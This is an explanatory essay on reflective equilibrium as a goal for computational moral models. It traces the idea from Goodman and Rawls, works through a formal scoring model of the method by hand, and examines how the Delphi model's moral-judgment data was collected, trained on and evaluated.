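# Reflective Equilibrium as a Target for Computational Moral Models

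## What reflective equilibrium is and what a computational moral model does

Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's moral judgments and general moral principles agree, after the person has revised each in light of the other. The term also names the method of reaching that state. The philosopher John Rawls coined the term in 1971, and the method is now the dominant one in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Some computer scientists have adopted reflective equilibrium as a goal for computational moral models, programs that take a description of a situation and return a moral verdict. A model that only learns to predict what people say also learns the mistakes they have in common, and these researchers hope that principles can correct some of those mistakes.

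Suppose a man gives a dull speech at his father's birthday party and asks his sister what she thought of it. She lies and says she enjoyed it, and she judges that she did nothing wrong. But she also accepts the principle that lying is wrong, which conflicts with her judgment. She can change the principle, perhaps to say that lying is wrong only when people will rely on what they are told, which her brother will not do here. Or she can withdraw the judgment, because she might notice that she would resent the same treatment and that the lie mostly spared her an awkward conversation. Either change affects other cases. The amended principle will permit other lies, which she may find harder to accept, and withdrawing the judgment will count against many other polite remarks. She is in reflective equilibrium when she has followed these consequences through and her principles and judgments fit together.

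### From inductive rules to principles of justice

Nelson Goodman described this two-way adjustment in logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). *Reflective equilibrium* (Brun, Betz and Beisbart, 2025) credits him with proposing the method. Goodman asked what justifies a rule of induction, a rule for reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, and answered that rules and particular inferences justify one another. People amend a rule when it yields an inference they refuse to accept, and they drop an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to amend.

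Goodman's puzzle about emeralds shows how a judgment can lead us to revise a rule. Every emerald examined so far is green. Every one is also "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. A rule that extends every observed regularity to new cases therefore implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. Nobody accepts this prediction, so the rule must be restricted to certain words. By contrast, a gambler who expects red because black has come up six times in a row should revise his judgment, because it breaks a rule about independent events that he has good reason to keep.

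Rawls had compared ethics to induction a few years before Goodman's book, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). The article grew out of his doctoral dissertation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. In it he asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for deciding between people's competing interests. Inductive logicians look for criteria for judging how far the evidence supports a theory. He proposed that moral philosophers should look in the same way for principles for judging whether a line of conduct is right, given the facts and the interests at stake.

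His procedure starts by choosing the people whose judgments count. These "competent moral judges" need no more than normal intelligence, but they must know ordinary facts about the world and the facts of the case. They must be reasonable, which for Rawls meant reasoning from evidence, looking for arguments on both sides, staying open to new ones and allowing for their own biases. They must also be able to appreciate other people's interests, through experience or imagination. Rawls refused to define competence by a person's verdicts or principles. He wanted to use the judges' verdicts to support principles, and such a definition would have made the argument circular.

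Next he selected among the judges' judgments. A *considered* judgment had to meet seven conditions:

1. The judge faces no punishment or other foreseeable consequence for deciding one way or the other.
2. The judge does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
3. The case involves an actual conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Preferably it is also an ordinary case and not an especially hard one.
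4. The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
5. The judge feels certain of the judgment.
6. The judgment is stable, in that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.
7. The judge did not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

The seventh condition guards against another form of circular reasoning. If a judge derives a verdict from a principle, that verdict cannot fairly test the principle. Machine-learning researchers keep test examples out of the training data for much the same reason.

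The third step is to find what Rawls called an explication of these judgments, a set of principles such that any competent person who applied them consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. In symbols, if *J*(*c*) is the considered judgment on case *c* and *P*(*c*) is the verdict that principles *P* yield for it, then *P* explicates the judgments when *P*(*c*) = *J*(*c*) for every case in the range. The principles must be general, and an average competent person must be able to understand them in ordinary language. There should be as few of them as possible, since a separate principle for each case would gain nothing. An explication is not a theory of what caused the judgments or an analysis of what moral words mean.

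Rawls proposed a set of principles and tested them on the Inquisition. One principle forbids denying a person's claim unless there is a reasonable expectation, based on evidence, that satisfying it would interfere with another person's claim. The inquisitors held that heretics increased the number of the damned. No inductive evidence supported that belief, so by this principle their proceedings were unjust.

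Successful explication was only the first of four tests for a principle. Competent judges should also come to accept the principle after free discussion, and it should help to resolve cases on which they disagree. The fourth test matters most for what came later. When a principle conflicts with some of the considered judgments, the judges should sometimes feel, on reflection, that the principle is right and the judgments are mistaken. Rawls's example was the rule that nobody deserves moral blame for character traits they could not have changed even by choosing to. People often break this rule, and often take the blame back once someone points out the conflict.

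Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls named the process and applied it to a larger task. The book's central device is the *original position*, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice for their society without knowing whether they are rich or poor, or what their aims in life are. To decide how to describe that situation, Rawls proposed to "work from both ends". A philosopher begins with weak and widely shared conditions on a fair choice, works out which principles would follow, and compares them with firm convictions about justice. Where the principles and convictions clash, the philosopher changes either the description of the situation or the convictions, and goes back and forth until they match. In a footnote, Rawls pointed to Goodman's remarks on inference as a parallel.

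### What counts as a considered judgment, and how firmly it stands

The conditions for a considered judgment are looser in the 1971 book. Rawls set aside judgments that people make with hesitation, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. The remaining judgments come from people with the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He no longer excluded hypothetical cases or required other judges to agree.

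Philosophers still dispute whether to filter out judgments held with little confidence. Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to discard a judgment at the start, since weak judgments will probably fall away during reflection anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right views who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. A confidence filter would remove those judgments, even though principles might have strengthened them. Michael Schmidt, whose paper Brun and colleagues summarise, leaves the filter out of his minimal definition of the method and treats it as an extra that needs its own defence. The dispute has practical consequences for a computational model, because whoever collects the training examples has to choose which judgments to include.

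Considered judgments also vary in generality. For Rawls in 1951, a typical considered judgment was a preference for one interest over its competitors, given the facts of a single case. By 1974 he held that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from verdicts on particular situations up to first principles. "Racial discrimination is unjust" is such a judgment, and it covers countless cases. Judgments and principles therefore differ in their role. A judgment is part of what the person already believes, while a principle covers more than one case and is a candidate for representing those beliefs in an orderly way. The sister at the party may believe that lying is wrong and also try out that same sentence as an account of her other beliefs about honesty.

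Rawls called convictions such as the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination "provisional fixed points". Any theory of justice is expected to fit them, and a poor fit counts against the theory, but even these convictions may have to change. Rawls did not treat any principle or particular conviction as self-evident. He held that justification comes from how they all support one another. He thought people were especially likely to give up a judgment when they found an explanation that undermines it, as the sister does when she sees whom her lie really spared. The equilibrium is also provisional, since a new case can upset it.

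How much weight a starting conviction deserves is less settled, though Catherine Elgin and Michael DePaul both accept that a person may give one up. Elgin gives initial commitments a presumption in their favour, arguing that people might otherwise make their beliefs coherent simply by ignoring whatever does not fit. DePaul gives them no such priority and allows for something like a moral conversion, after which a person keeps little of their old view.

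### Narrow and wide equilibrium

A person could easily make their judgments and principles agree by considering only principles that roughly match their existing opinions and smoothing out a few irregularities. Philosophers call the result a narrow reflective equilibrium. In a wide one, the person also considers rival principles and the philosophical arguments for and against them, and may end up with very different views. Rawls held that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, but he doubted that anyone could fully reach it, since nobody can examine every possible theory. He settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar alternatives.

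Norman Daniels developed the wide version in a 1979 article. He described three sets of beliefs that must fit together: considered moral judgments, moral principles, and background theories. A background theory may be moral, such as an account of what a person is, or non-moral, such as a finding in psychology. If psychologists showed that people who tell white lies regularly underestimate how much their listeners mind, the sister would have a reason, independent of her principles and her other judgments, to distrust her judgment.

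Daniels required background theories to have independent support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a failure to meet this requirement. Someone convinced that nobody should be very badly off adopts that as a principle, then defends it with two further theories: that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. If he believes the second theory only because of his original conviction, he has counted that conviction twice. DePaul thinks the requirement is unnecessary, because a person who invented theories in this way would not be following the method at all. But Daniels was worried about more than deliberate cheating, since a principle can match every judgment in a sample by accident. An independent theory provides some check on that, as does a larger sample, which DePaul points out, and the two checks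 can be used together.

### What a computational moral model computes

A computational moral model is a function *f* from descriptions of cases to verdicts. It need not contain any principle that a person could read. The running example here is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues present in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). Delphi takes a short English phrase or question and returns a yes-or-no answer or a brief comment. It returns "it's wrong" for "killing a bear", "it's okay" for "killing a bear to save a child", and "it's wrong" for "killing a bear to please a child". Training adjusts *f* until its outputs agree with a large collection of human judgments, in the hope that it will also agree with people about cases outside the collection.

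Whether an output is correct depends on what the function is for. Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be right or wrong, while normative ethics studies what is right or wrong. A model could accurately describe the verdicts common in a slaveholding society and still be a terrible guide to conduct. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, and they released its training data without endorsing the judgments in it as correct.

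A second distinction is between top-down and bottom-up ways of building the function, terms that Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* made familiar in machine ethics. In a top-down approach, designers give the program stated rules or an ethical theory to apply. In a bottom-up approach, the program learns moral patterns from examples or experience. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for working bottom-up. The first is that abstract rules are hard for a program to apply when they conflict, as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" do in a case like the sister's. The second is that learning from many people's views leaves less room for the researchers' own values. The history of rule-based AI supports the first reason, since such systems proved brittle with varied real-world inputs. The second holds only in part, because the researchers still choose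 whose judgments to collect and about what, and they concede that some of their choices involved value judgments.

Their paper contrasts "bottom-up, descriptive and example based" with "top-down, prescriptive and rule based", but a model can combine features from both groups. A programmer could write down the rules of a religious court in order to predict its rulings, which is top-down and descriptive. Another could train a model on the decisions of one trusted judge and then act on its advice, which is bottom-up and normative in purpose. Rawls's 1951 explication also mixes the two. He called it an empirical inquiry into actual judgments, but it produces a short list of principles, which he hoped would turn out to be justified.

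### How Delphi's authors read Rawls

The Delphi team describe Rawls's method as developing in two stages, both in the preprint by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, and in the later article. On their account, he proposed a bottom-up method in 1951 that would capture patterns of human ethics "via crowdsourcing moral opinions of a wide variety of people", and in 1971 he added top-down constraints because widely held beliefs can be prejudiced. Delphi carries out the first stage, and the team hope that later systems will add the second.

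The 1951 paper lends this some support. Rawls kept the intelligence requirement for judges low so as not to restrict moral insight to the brilliant, and he rejected choosing judges by race or class. He also expected individual leanings to cancel out once an explication covered many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. Crowdworkers who answer from intuition, without consulting a theory, probably also satisfy his seventh condition.

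Crowdsourced judgments do not meet several of Rawls's other conditions. The third requires an actual conflict between people, which a phrase such as "killing a bear to please a child" does not describe. The fourth requires that someone inquire into the facts and hear the parties, and nobody has done so. Rawls wrote that his procedure was not concerned with judgments outside his selected class, whereas a crowdsourced collection includes whatever its contributors say about the phrases they are given. The difference matters because averaging removes only errors that vary from person to person. It does not remove a prejudice that most contributors share, and Jiang and colleagues name this as the crucial limit of their approach. They also mention critics who question the competence of the judges in studies of this kind.

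The two-stage chronology is weaker still. The fourth test in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* already lets a principle overturn considered judgments, and the whole procedure aims at stated principles from the start. A neural network with 11 billion parameters, the size of the one underlying Delphi, may match people's verdicts closely, but it is not an explication in Rawls's sense because nobody can read it as a set of principles and apply them. Rawls noted that his 1971 account of moral theory follows the general point of view of the earlier paper, though the later account leaves somewhat more room for a complicated model. He compared the sense of justice to a speaker's sense of grammar, which no list of familiar rules captures. He thought that describing the sense of justice might eventually require fairly sophisticated mathematics. He still wanted principles that lead to the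 judgments, and said that a list of the judgments alone would not be enough.

Rawls used the phrase "work from both ends" more narrowly in *A Theory of Justice* than the Delphi papers do. Jiang and colleagues take the ends to be principles of justice from above and patterns in popular judgment from below. For Rawls, they were the conditions on a fair choice of principles and the considered convictions of the person reflecting. By then he had largely set aside other people's judgments. He wrote that only the views of the reader and the author counted for the book's purposes, and that other people's opinions served "only to clear our own heads".

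## Stating reflective equilibrium as a precise target

Rawls left it to the person reflecting to recognise when principles and convictions match, but a program needs a definition of a match. The definition has to settle, for example, whether one sweeping principle that contradicts two judgments is better than a long list of verdicts that contradicts only one. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) supply such a definition in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Some philosophers had doubted that the method could be spelled out consistently, and the three set out to show that it can, with rules exact enough for a computer to apply.

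### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model represents a topic by a *sentence pool*, a finite list of relevant sentences together with the negation of each. It links these sentences through deductively valid arguments whose premises and conclusions all come from the pool. The user specifies the pool and the arguments at the start, and neither changes afterwards.

The sister at the birthday party can serve as an example. Suppose the pool contains these four sentences and their negations:

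- *p*: Lying is always wrong.
- *a*: It was wrong to lie about the speech.
- *b*: It is wrong to tell a host that a bad dinner was delicious.
- *c*: It is wrong to tell a car buyer that worn brakes are sound.

The principle *p* implies *a*, *b* and *c*. It follows that anyone who denies one of those three must also deny *p*.

An agent's *commitments* are the sentences she currently accepts. She need not have a view on every sentence in the pool. She may not accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may contain less obvious contradictions. For example, the sister starts out accepting *p*, not-*a*, not-*b* and *c*, which cannot all be true.

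A *theory* is a set of sentences that the agent uses as principles, and its *content* is everything that follows from them. Any sentence in the pool can be a principle, even a verdict on a single case. Theories, unlike commitments, must be fully consistent. In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent theory would account for any judgment, as Freivogel (2023) explains in *Virtuously Circular*, a dissertation on the model. When a sentence serves as both a commitment and a principle, the agent can drop it in one role and keep it in the other.

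### How the model scores a state

Three measures, each running from 0 to 1, rate a pair consisting of a set of commitments and a theory. *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, with a sentence and its negation counted as one.

*Account* measures how well the theory's content agrees with the commitments:

account = 1 − (*D* / *N*)²

*D* is the sum of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts, 1 for each commitment that it neither implies nor contradicts, and 0.3 for each sentence that it implies but on which the agent has no view. The last penalty gives the agent a reason to accept what follows from views she already holds.

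*Systematicity* depends on the theory alone. With *k* principles and *m* sentences in the content,

systematicity = 1 − ((*k* − 1) / *m*)²

and a theory with no principles scores 0. Without some such measure, as Freivogel points out, an agent could account for all her commitments by listing each of them as a principle.

*Faithfulness* compares the present commitments with the initial ones:

faithfulness = 1 − (*L* / *N*)²

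Here *L* is the number of initial commitments that the agent now denies or has simply dropped. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score *Z* is a weighted sum. The weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and Beisbart and colleagues use these in their examples:

*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Because the formula squares the proportion of mismatches, small departures lower account only slightly. In a pool of four, one mismatch lowers it by 1/16, two by 4/16 and three by 9/16. Neither Goodman nor Rawls requires this squaring, and it affects the results.

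### The sister's case, worked by hand

The procedure begins with the initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, in this case an empty one. It then alternates between two steps. The first holds the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest *Z*. The second holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest *Z*. If several options tie for best, the procedure keeps the current one if it is among them and otherwise chooses at random. It stops when neither step changes anything.

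| Step | Theory | Commitments | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | *p*, not-*a*, not-*b*, *c* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1. Choose theory | *p* | *p*, not-*a*, not-*b*, *c* | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.913 |
| 2. Choose commitments | *p* | *p*, *a*, *b*, *c* | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 3. Choose theory | no change | no change | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| 4. Choose commitments | no change | no change | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.975 |

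At step 1 the theory *p* contradicts two of her commitments, so *D* is 2 and account is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. A rival theory lists her three verdicts, not-*a*, not-*b* and *c*. It contradicts only her commitment to *p*, so its account is higher, at 0.9375. But it uses three principles to cover four sentences, so its systematicity is 0.75 and its total score is 0.841. At step 2 she gives up both verdicts about polite lies. This raises account by 0.25 and lowers faithfulness by the same amount, but account has the larger weight, so the total score rises.

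Now suppose the weights are 0.60 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.30 for faithfulness. At step 1 the list of verdicts scores 0.938 and *p* scores 0.850. At step 2 the sister gives up *p*, accepts its negation and keeps all three verdicts, for a final score of 0.956. The choice between the two sets of weights therefore determines whether she condemns her own white lie or abandons the rule against lying. *p* outscores the list at step 1 whenever the weight on systematicity is more than three-quarters of the weight on account.

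The second outcome is a poor theory because the agent has adopted only a list of judgments, which Rawls said would not be enough. A better principle might have prevented this, but the pool does not contain one. Suppose we add *q*, "a lie is wrong exactly when someone will rely on it", and assume that nobody relies on praise for a speech or a dinner. Then *q* implies not-*a*, not-*b* and *c*. With the original weights, *q* beats *p* at the first step by 0.976 to 0.926. The sister ends up accepting *q*, keeping her three verdicts and giving up *p*, with a score of 0.996. Adding one sentence to the pool has reversed the result without any change in the weights, but the procedure could never have found *q* by itself.

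### Fixed points, global optima and full equilibria

Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the state an agent should aim for from the process of looking for it. A *fixed point* is a state that neither step of the process changes. A *global optimum* is a state with the highest *Z* of all combinations of commitments and theory, given the initial commitments. A *full equilibrium* is a global optimum in which the theory implies all the commitments and nothing else. In a weaker kind of equilibrium, also a global optimum, the theory and commitments only have to be consistent with each other.

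The process always reaches a fixed point, because no step lowers the score and there are only finitely many states. But it can miss the global optimum, because it never changes the theory and the commitments at the same time. This happens in the sister's case if we swap the two largest weights, putting 0.55 on account and 0.35 on systematicity. The process first picks the list of three verdicts as the theory, and she gives up *p*. Next it removes one verdict from the theory, because a shorter theory is more systematic. She then drops that verdict from her commitments too, since no principle implies it any longer. The same happens to a second verdict. When the process stops, she believes only that one of the two polite lies was not wrong and that lying is not always wrong. Her theory and commitments agree perfectly and score 0.944, but keeping *p* and reversing the two verdicts would have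 scored 0.975.

Part of the problem is the measure of systematicity. When *k* is 1, the fraction is zero, so every theory with a single principle gets the maximum score, however little it implies.

A milder version of this shedding occurs in one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples. The pool has seven sentences, including two rival principles that each imply several of the others. The agent starts with five commitments, and neither principle alone covers all of them. Its first theory consists of one of the principles plus a commitment which that principle doesn't cover and which acts as its own principle. Two steps later the agent drops this leftover commitment from the theory, and in the next step it drops it from its commitments too, though nothing the agent accepts contradicts it. By the formulas above, dropping the commitment adds 0.0071 to the score through account and subtracts 0.0061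 through faithfulness. Elgin's worry about ignoring whatever does not fit applies here, and the 0.10 weight on faithfulness is too small to keep the agent from dropping the commitment.

Beisbart and colleagues ran the process on the seven-sentence topic from 500 random sets of initial commitments. In 95% of the runs the fixed point was a global optimum, and 75% of those were full equilibria. When they kept their four example cases and varied the weights at random, the figures were 88% and 65%. These results are encouraging but cover only one very small topic. Larger simulation studies have since varied the topic as well.

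Freivogel contrasts two views of how the method of reflective equilibrium provides justification. On the first, being in equilibrium is enough, and the process is only a means of getting there. On the second, which he attributes to T. M. Scanlon, any justification depends on the details of how the person reached equilibrium. The scores above fit the first view, since they depend on the initial commitments and the present state but not on the steps in between. A program that found the best state by trying every combination would score as well as one that reached it by reasoning. On Scanlon's view, an evaluator would have to examine the record of revisions and the reasons for each.

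### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

An older approach, from Thagard and Verbeurgt's *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997), has no separate theory. It starts with a set of elements, which in ethics are principles and judgments, and divides them into accepted and rejected. Two elements have a positive constraint between them if they support each other and a negative one if they conflict. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it accepts both elements or rejects both, and a negative constraint if it accepts exactly one. Each constraint has a weight, and the most coherent division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

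For the sister, the elements are *p*, not-*a*, not-*b* and *c*. *p* has a positive constraint with *c* and negative constraints with not-*a* and not-*b*. If each constraint has weight 1, accepting *p* and *c* and rejecting the other two satisfies all three. Rejecting only *p* satisfies two, because *c* is then accepted without *p*. The lower score is odd, since it is logically consistent to condemn the lie about the brakes while denying that all lies are wrong. It arises because the constraint is symmetric, whereas *p* implies *c* but *c* does not imply *p*.

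More seriously, the symmetry means that exchanging the accepted and rejected sets never changes which constraints a division satisfies. The sister could therefore accept both polite lies, reject *p* and stop condemning the lie about the brakes, and this division would also score 3. The definition can distinguish a sensible moral outlook from its exact reverse only if someone adds a preference for certain elements, perhaps by fixing a few judgments as accepted.

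With 100 elements there are more than 10³⁰ possible divisions, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best one is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every instance would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. One of their algorithms is guaranteed to reach at least 0.878 of the best possible weight. A simple neural network has no such guarantee but gave equivalent results in their tests, apart from ties. The guarantee covers only the total weight, so a division could come close to the best weight and still accept the wrong principle.

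*Computational models of ethical decision-making* (Yilmaz, Franco-Watkins and Kroecker, 2017) brought this framework to machine ethics. It combines reflective equilibrium with Thagard's account of coherence so that a system can weigh several ethical principles at once and manage conflicts between them according to context. Beisbart and colleagues object that such a model misses the core of reflective equilibrium because it never checks the agent's commitments against a separate theory. The objection is fair if the aim is to improve a whole moral outlook. It has less force when a system only has to decide one case in which several principles conflict, and the hybrid version of Delphi uses a related technique, MAX-SAT, for that purpose. Whether coherence should guide practical decisions at all is also disputed. *Computation, Coherence, and Ethical Reasoning* (2007) argues against the role Thagard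 gives it there, though not against every appeal to coherence.

### Is the method empty?

Peter Singer and Joseph Raz thought that reflective equilibrium had too little content to be worth making precise. Singer's objection came out of a dispute about trolley cases, in which many people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Singer argued that this difference comes from evolved emotional responses to close-up violence and has no moral importance. He concluded that the method is wrong to give such judgments a central role.

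A defender of wide equilibrium can accept all this and add Singer's evolutionary claim to the background theories, where it may lead people to revise their judgments. Singer considers a method that can absorb any criticism this way "close to vacuous". Raz similarly objected that wide equilibrium leaves philosophers with the ordinary arguments about which methods and theories are best, and so is not a distinct method.

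According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon conceded that the charge is largely correct, since wide equilibrium does take in what look like rival methods. But he argued that the method still rules out declaring any class of judgments or principles justified before the process begins, or leaving any class of considered judgments out of it. Some moral philosophers have proposed doing what these conditions forbid, so the method does have opponents and is not compatible with everything. However, the method gives little help to two people who both accept it and still disagree.

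The formal model helps them more. In the original four-sentence example, there are 5,022 possible combinations of commitments and theory, and exactly one is best under the default weights, so the procedure is not empty. But someone must first supply the weights, the pool, the arguments and the initial commitments, and the sister's case shows how much the result depends on the weights and the pool.

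Singer and his opponents would still disagree about how to set these inputs. He could leave the footbridge judgment out of the initial commitments, but Scanlon's second condition forbids this if it is a considered judgment. Or he could give faithfulness a low weight, but this would weaken every initial commitment, including those he shares with his opponents. Neither side could use the model to show that its own settings were right.

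Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that particular weights might be characteristic of reflective equilibrium, that the weights might depend on the topic, or that each agent might be free to choose them, though they admit this last option could make the method look quite arbitrary. For the first option, they propose to find the characteristic weights by looking for results that match what the method's supporters expect, but weights chosen that way could hardly count as evidence that those expectations were right.

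Even so, turning the dispute into one about weights is some progress, because people can then calculate whether their disagreement changes the result. Richard Brandt objected that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In the model, whether it is depends largely on the weight given to faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that if several sets of weights yield the same global optima, so does every weighted average of them. So if two people prefer different weights but get the same optima, any compromise that averages their weights will give those optima too.

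### What the model leaves out

The model counts all commitments equally. Dropping the conviction that racial discrimination is unjust lowers faithfulness as much as dropping a passing opinion about dinner parties, so the model has no equivalent of Rawls's provisional fixed points. Beisbart and colleagues say that weights for individual commitments would be easy to add, but that they left them out to keep the number of adjustable settings low.

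The model also gives sentences no internal structure, so "all emeralds are grue" counts as one principle, exactly as simple as "all emeralds are green". The model can avoid Goodman's puzzle only if its user keeps such sentences out of the pool. And since every argument is deductive, many ordinary moral principles cannot account for judgments about particular cases. "Lying is usually wrong", for example, implies nothing about any particular lie.

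The size of the search is another obstacle, because at each step the program evaluates every possible set of commitments or every possible theory. A pool of 100 sentences and their negations allows about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets of commitments. Beisbart and colleagues suggest changing at most one commitment at a time, which would also be closer to the piecemeal adjustment Goodman described.

The model's largest omission is background theories. It includes only commitments and a theory that systematises them, so it is a model of narrow equilibrium. Beisbart and colleagues propose two ways to widen it. The user can include arguments that are valid only given some background theory, or can add the background theory to the pool as a fixed set of sentences that the agent may not contradict. Both would let a background theory rule out certain combinations of views, but the agent still could not revise that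 theory, which in a wide equilibrium should be open to change like everything else.

Neither addition captures how background theories often work. The imagined psychological finding about white lies makes the sister's verdict that her lie was acceptable less credible, without contradicting it or implying that the lie was wrong. To represent this, the model would need a degree of credibility for each commitment and a rule for how evidence changes it. It would also need a record of where each background theory came from, to apply Daniels's requirement of independent support. Without that record, a user could add an argument solely to protect a favourite judgment, and the score would be the same as if the argument rested on independent evidence.

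## Collecting moral judgments and training a model to predict them

The formal model takes an agent's initial commitments as given. Anyone who builds a working system has to collect them and decide whose judgments to ask for, about which cases, under what conditions, and how to handle disagreement. These decisions limit what a descriptive model can learn, because it is trained only to reproduce the answers in its data.

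### The contents of the Norm Bank

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations. Jiang and colleagues assembled it from four existing datasets.

| Source | Approximate size | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Moral and immoral actions within short narratives |
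| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, with labels for offensive or lewd implications |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with a fairly clear answer |

Nearly nine-tenths of the material comes from Social Chemistry, so the choices behind that dataset matter far more than those behind the other three.

The team used templates to turn the data into two kinds of questions and answers. For the 478,000 yes-or-no examples, they paired a rule of thumb with its reverse. Delphi should agree with the statement based on the rule about protecting feelings ("yes, it is kind") and reject the reversed statement, "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". In the free-form kind, which has about 1.2 million examples, Delphi takes a description of an action and returns one of three labels (good, bad, or a matter of personal discretion) with a short comment such as "it is rude". The same action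 may appear alone, with its situation, or with both its situation and the agent's intention, and each version may also appear as a question.

The figure of 1.7 million therefore overstates how many separate judgments people made. For ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the team also took comments that matched each label from a handmade list, instead of having people write each one. If variants of the same situation appear in both the training and test data, a model can score well on the test by recognising situations it saw in training.

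The contributors were mostly educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues had no access to the original annotators, so they relied on whatever demographic details the source papers gave. They included a broad range of judgments, from manners to serious wrongs, citing psychologists who doubt there is a clear line between morality and social convention. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) instead told their annotators to set etiquette and legality aside unless directly relevant, to assume ordinary circumstances and to add no facts of their own. A person who followed both sets of instructions honestly could give different answers about wearing a bright orange shirt to a funeral.

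Researchers usually settle disagreement between annotators by a vote. Machidon and colleagues had three people judge each item and used the majority's answer as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth. A majority label is easy to use, but it doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous or two to one.

### How the collection compares with Rawls's conditions

Rawls intended his seven conditions from 1951 for judgments that could support moral principles, so they are a demanding standard for data that only describes opinion. The comparison still matters because Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of his procedure.

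| Rawls's condition | Norm Bank | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for the answer | Probably met | The verdicts had no direct consequences for contributors, though crowdworkers who need good approval ratings have some reason to give expected answers |
| No personal gain | Probably met | Contributors were mostly judging strangers |
| An actual conflict of interests, preferably ordinary | Partly met | The cases are mostly ordinary, but a phrase like "ignoring a phone call" describes no dispute |
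| Careful inquiry and a fair hearing | Unmet | Contributors worked from short descriptions and heard from nobody involved |
| Certainty | Unknown | The labels carry no measure of confidence |
| Agreement among competent judges at other times and places | Unknown | Most contributors came from one country and one period |
| No conscious use of principles | Unclear | Most of the labels come from rules of thumb, which are themselves small generalisations |

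The last row would favour the Norm Bank more if contributors had only given intuitive verdicts on cases. Someone who writes "it is rude to talk loudly in a library" has stated a rule, and the verdict on the action comes from that rule. Rawls later allowed general judgments, so this does not disqualify such statements, but it makes them a weaker independent test of principles.

Rawls's looser 1971 conditions are also hard to check, because the labels don't show whether a contributor was upset, hurried or motivated to get the answer right.

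### Training Delphi

Training had three stages. In the first, T5-11B, a general language model from Google, learned from a large body of text. In the second, further training on questions about common sense turned T5-11B into UNICORN. Jiang and colleagues started from UNICORN because moral verdicts often depend on ordinary facts. For example, one has to know that live sockets are dangerous to see what is wrong with asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

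In the third stage they trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank. The model reads a query *x* and assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of the answer. Training adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = − Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the successive pieces of the answer in the data. The loss is small when the model gives the recorded answer a high probability. The team made 400,000 updates with 16 examples each, about four passes through the data, in roughly 72 hours.

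Suppose 70% of the recorded answers to a question are "it's bad" and 30% are "it's okay". The model minimizes its loss by giving these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it then reports only the likelier answer, it will always output "it's bad", even though it has also learned the minority's view. If the data contains only the majority label, the model never learns the minority's view.

### How accurate Delphi is

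The main result is 92.8% accuracy on Norm Bank examples that Delphi had not seen in training. The article's introduction describes this as the rate at which Delphi's predictions matched the crowdworkers' labels, but the caption to the results chart describes an evaluation of 1,000 sampled examples by human annotators. In the team's human evaluation, three crowdworkers decided by majority vote whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible. That is easier than matching the labels, since a person may find both "it's okay" and "it's nice" plausible. The automatic scoring is also lenient, because it counts "good" and "discretionary" as the same answer.

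Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, and 93.2% with all of them, so about a thousand times as much data roughly halved the errors. Much of what Delphi needed was probably already in UNICORN, with the first few examples mainly teaching it how to answer. The kind of example also mattered. A model trained on a mixture of plain actions ("speaking") and actions in context ("speaking loudly in a library") reached 89.7%, while one trained on seven times as many examples of plain actions alone reached 87.1%.

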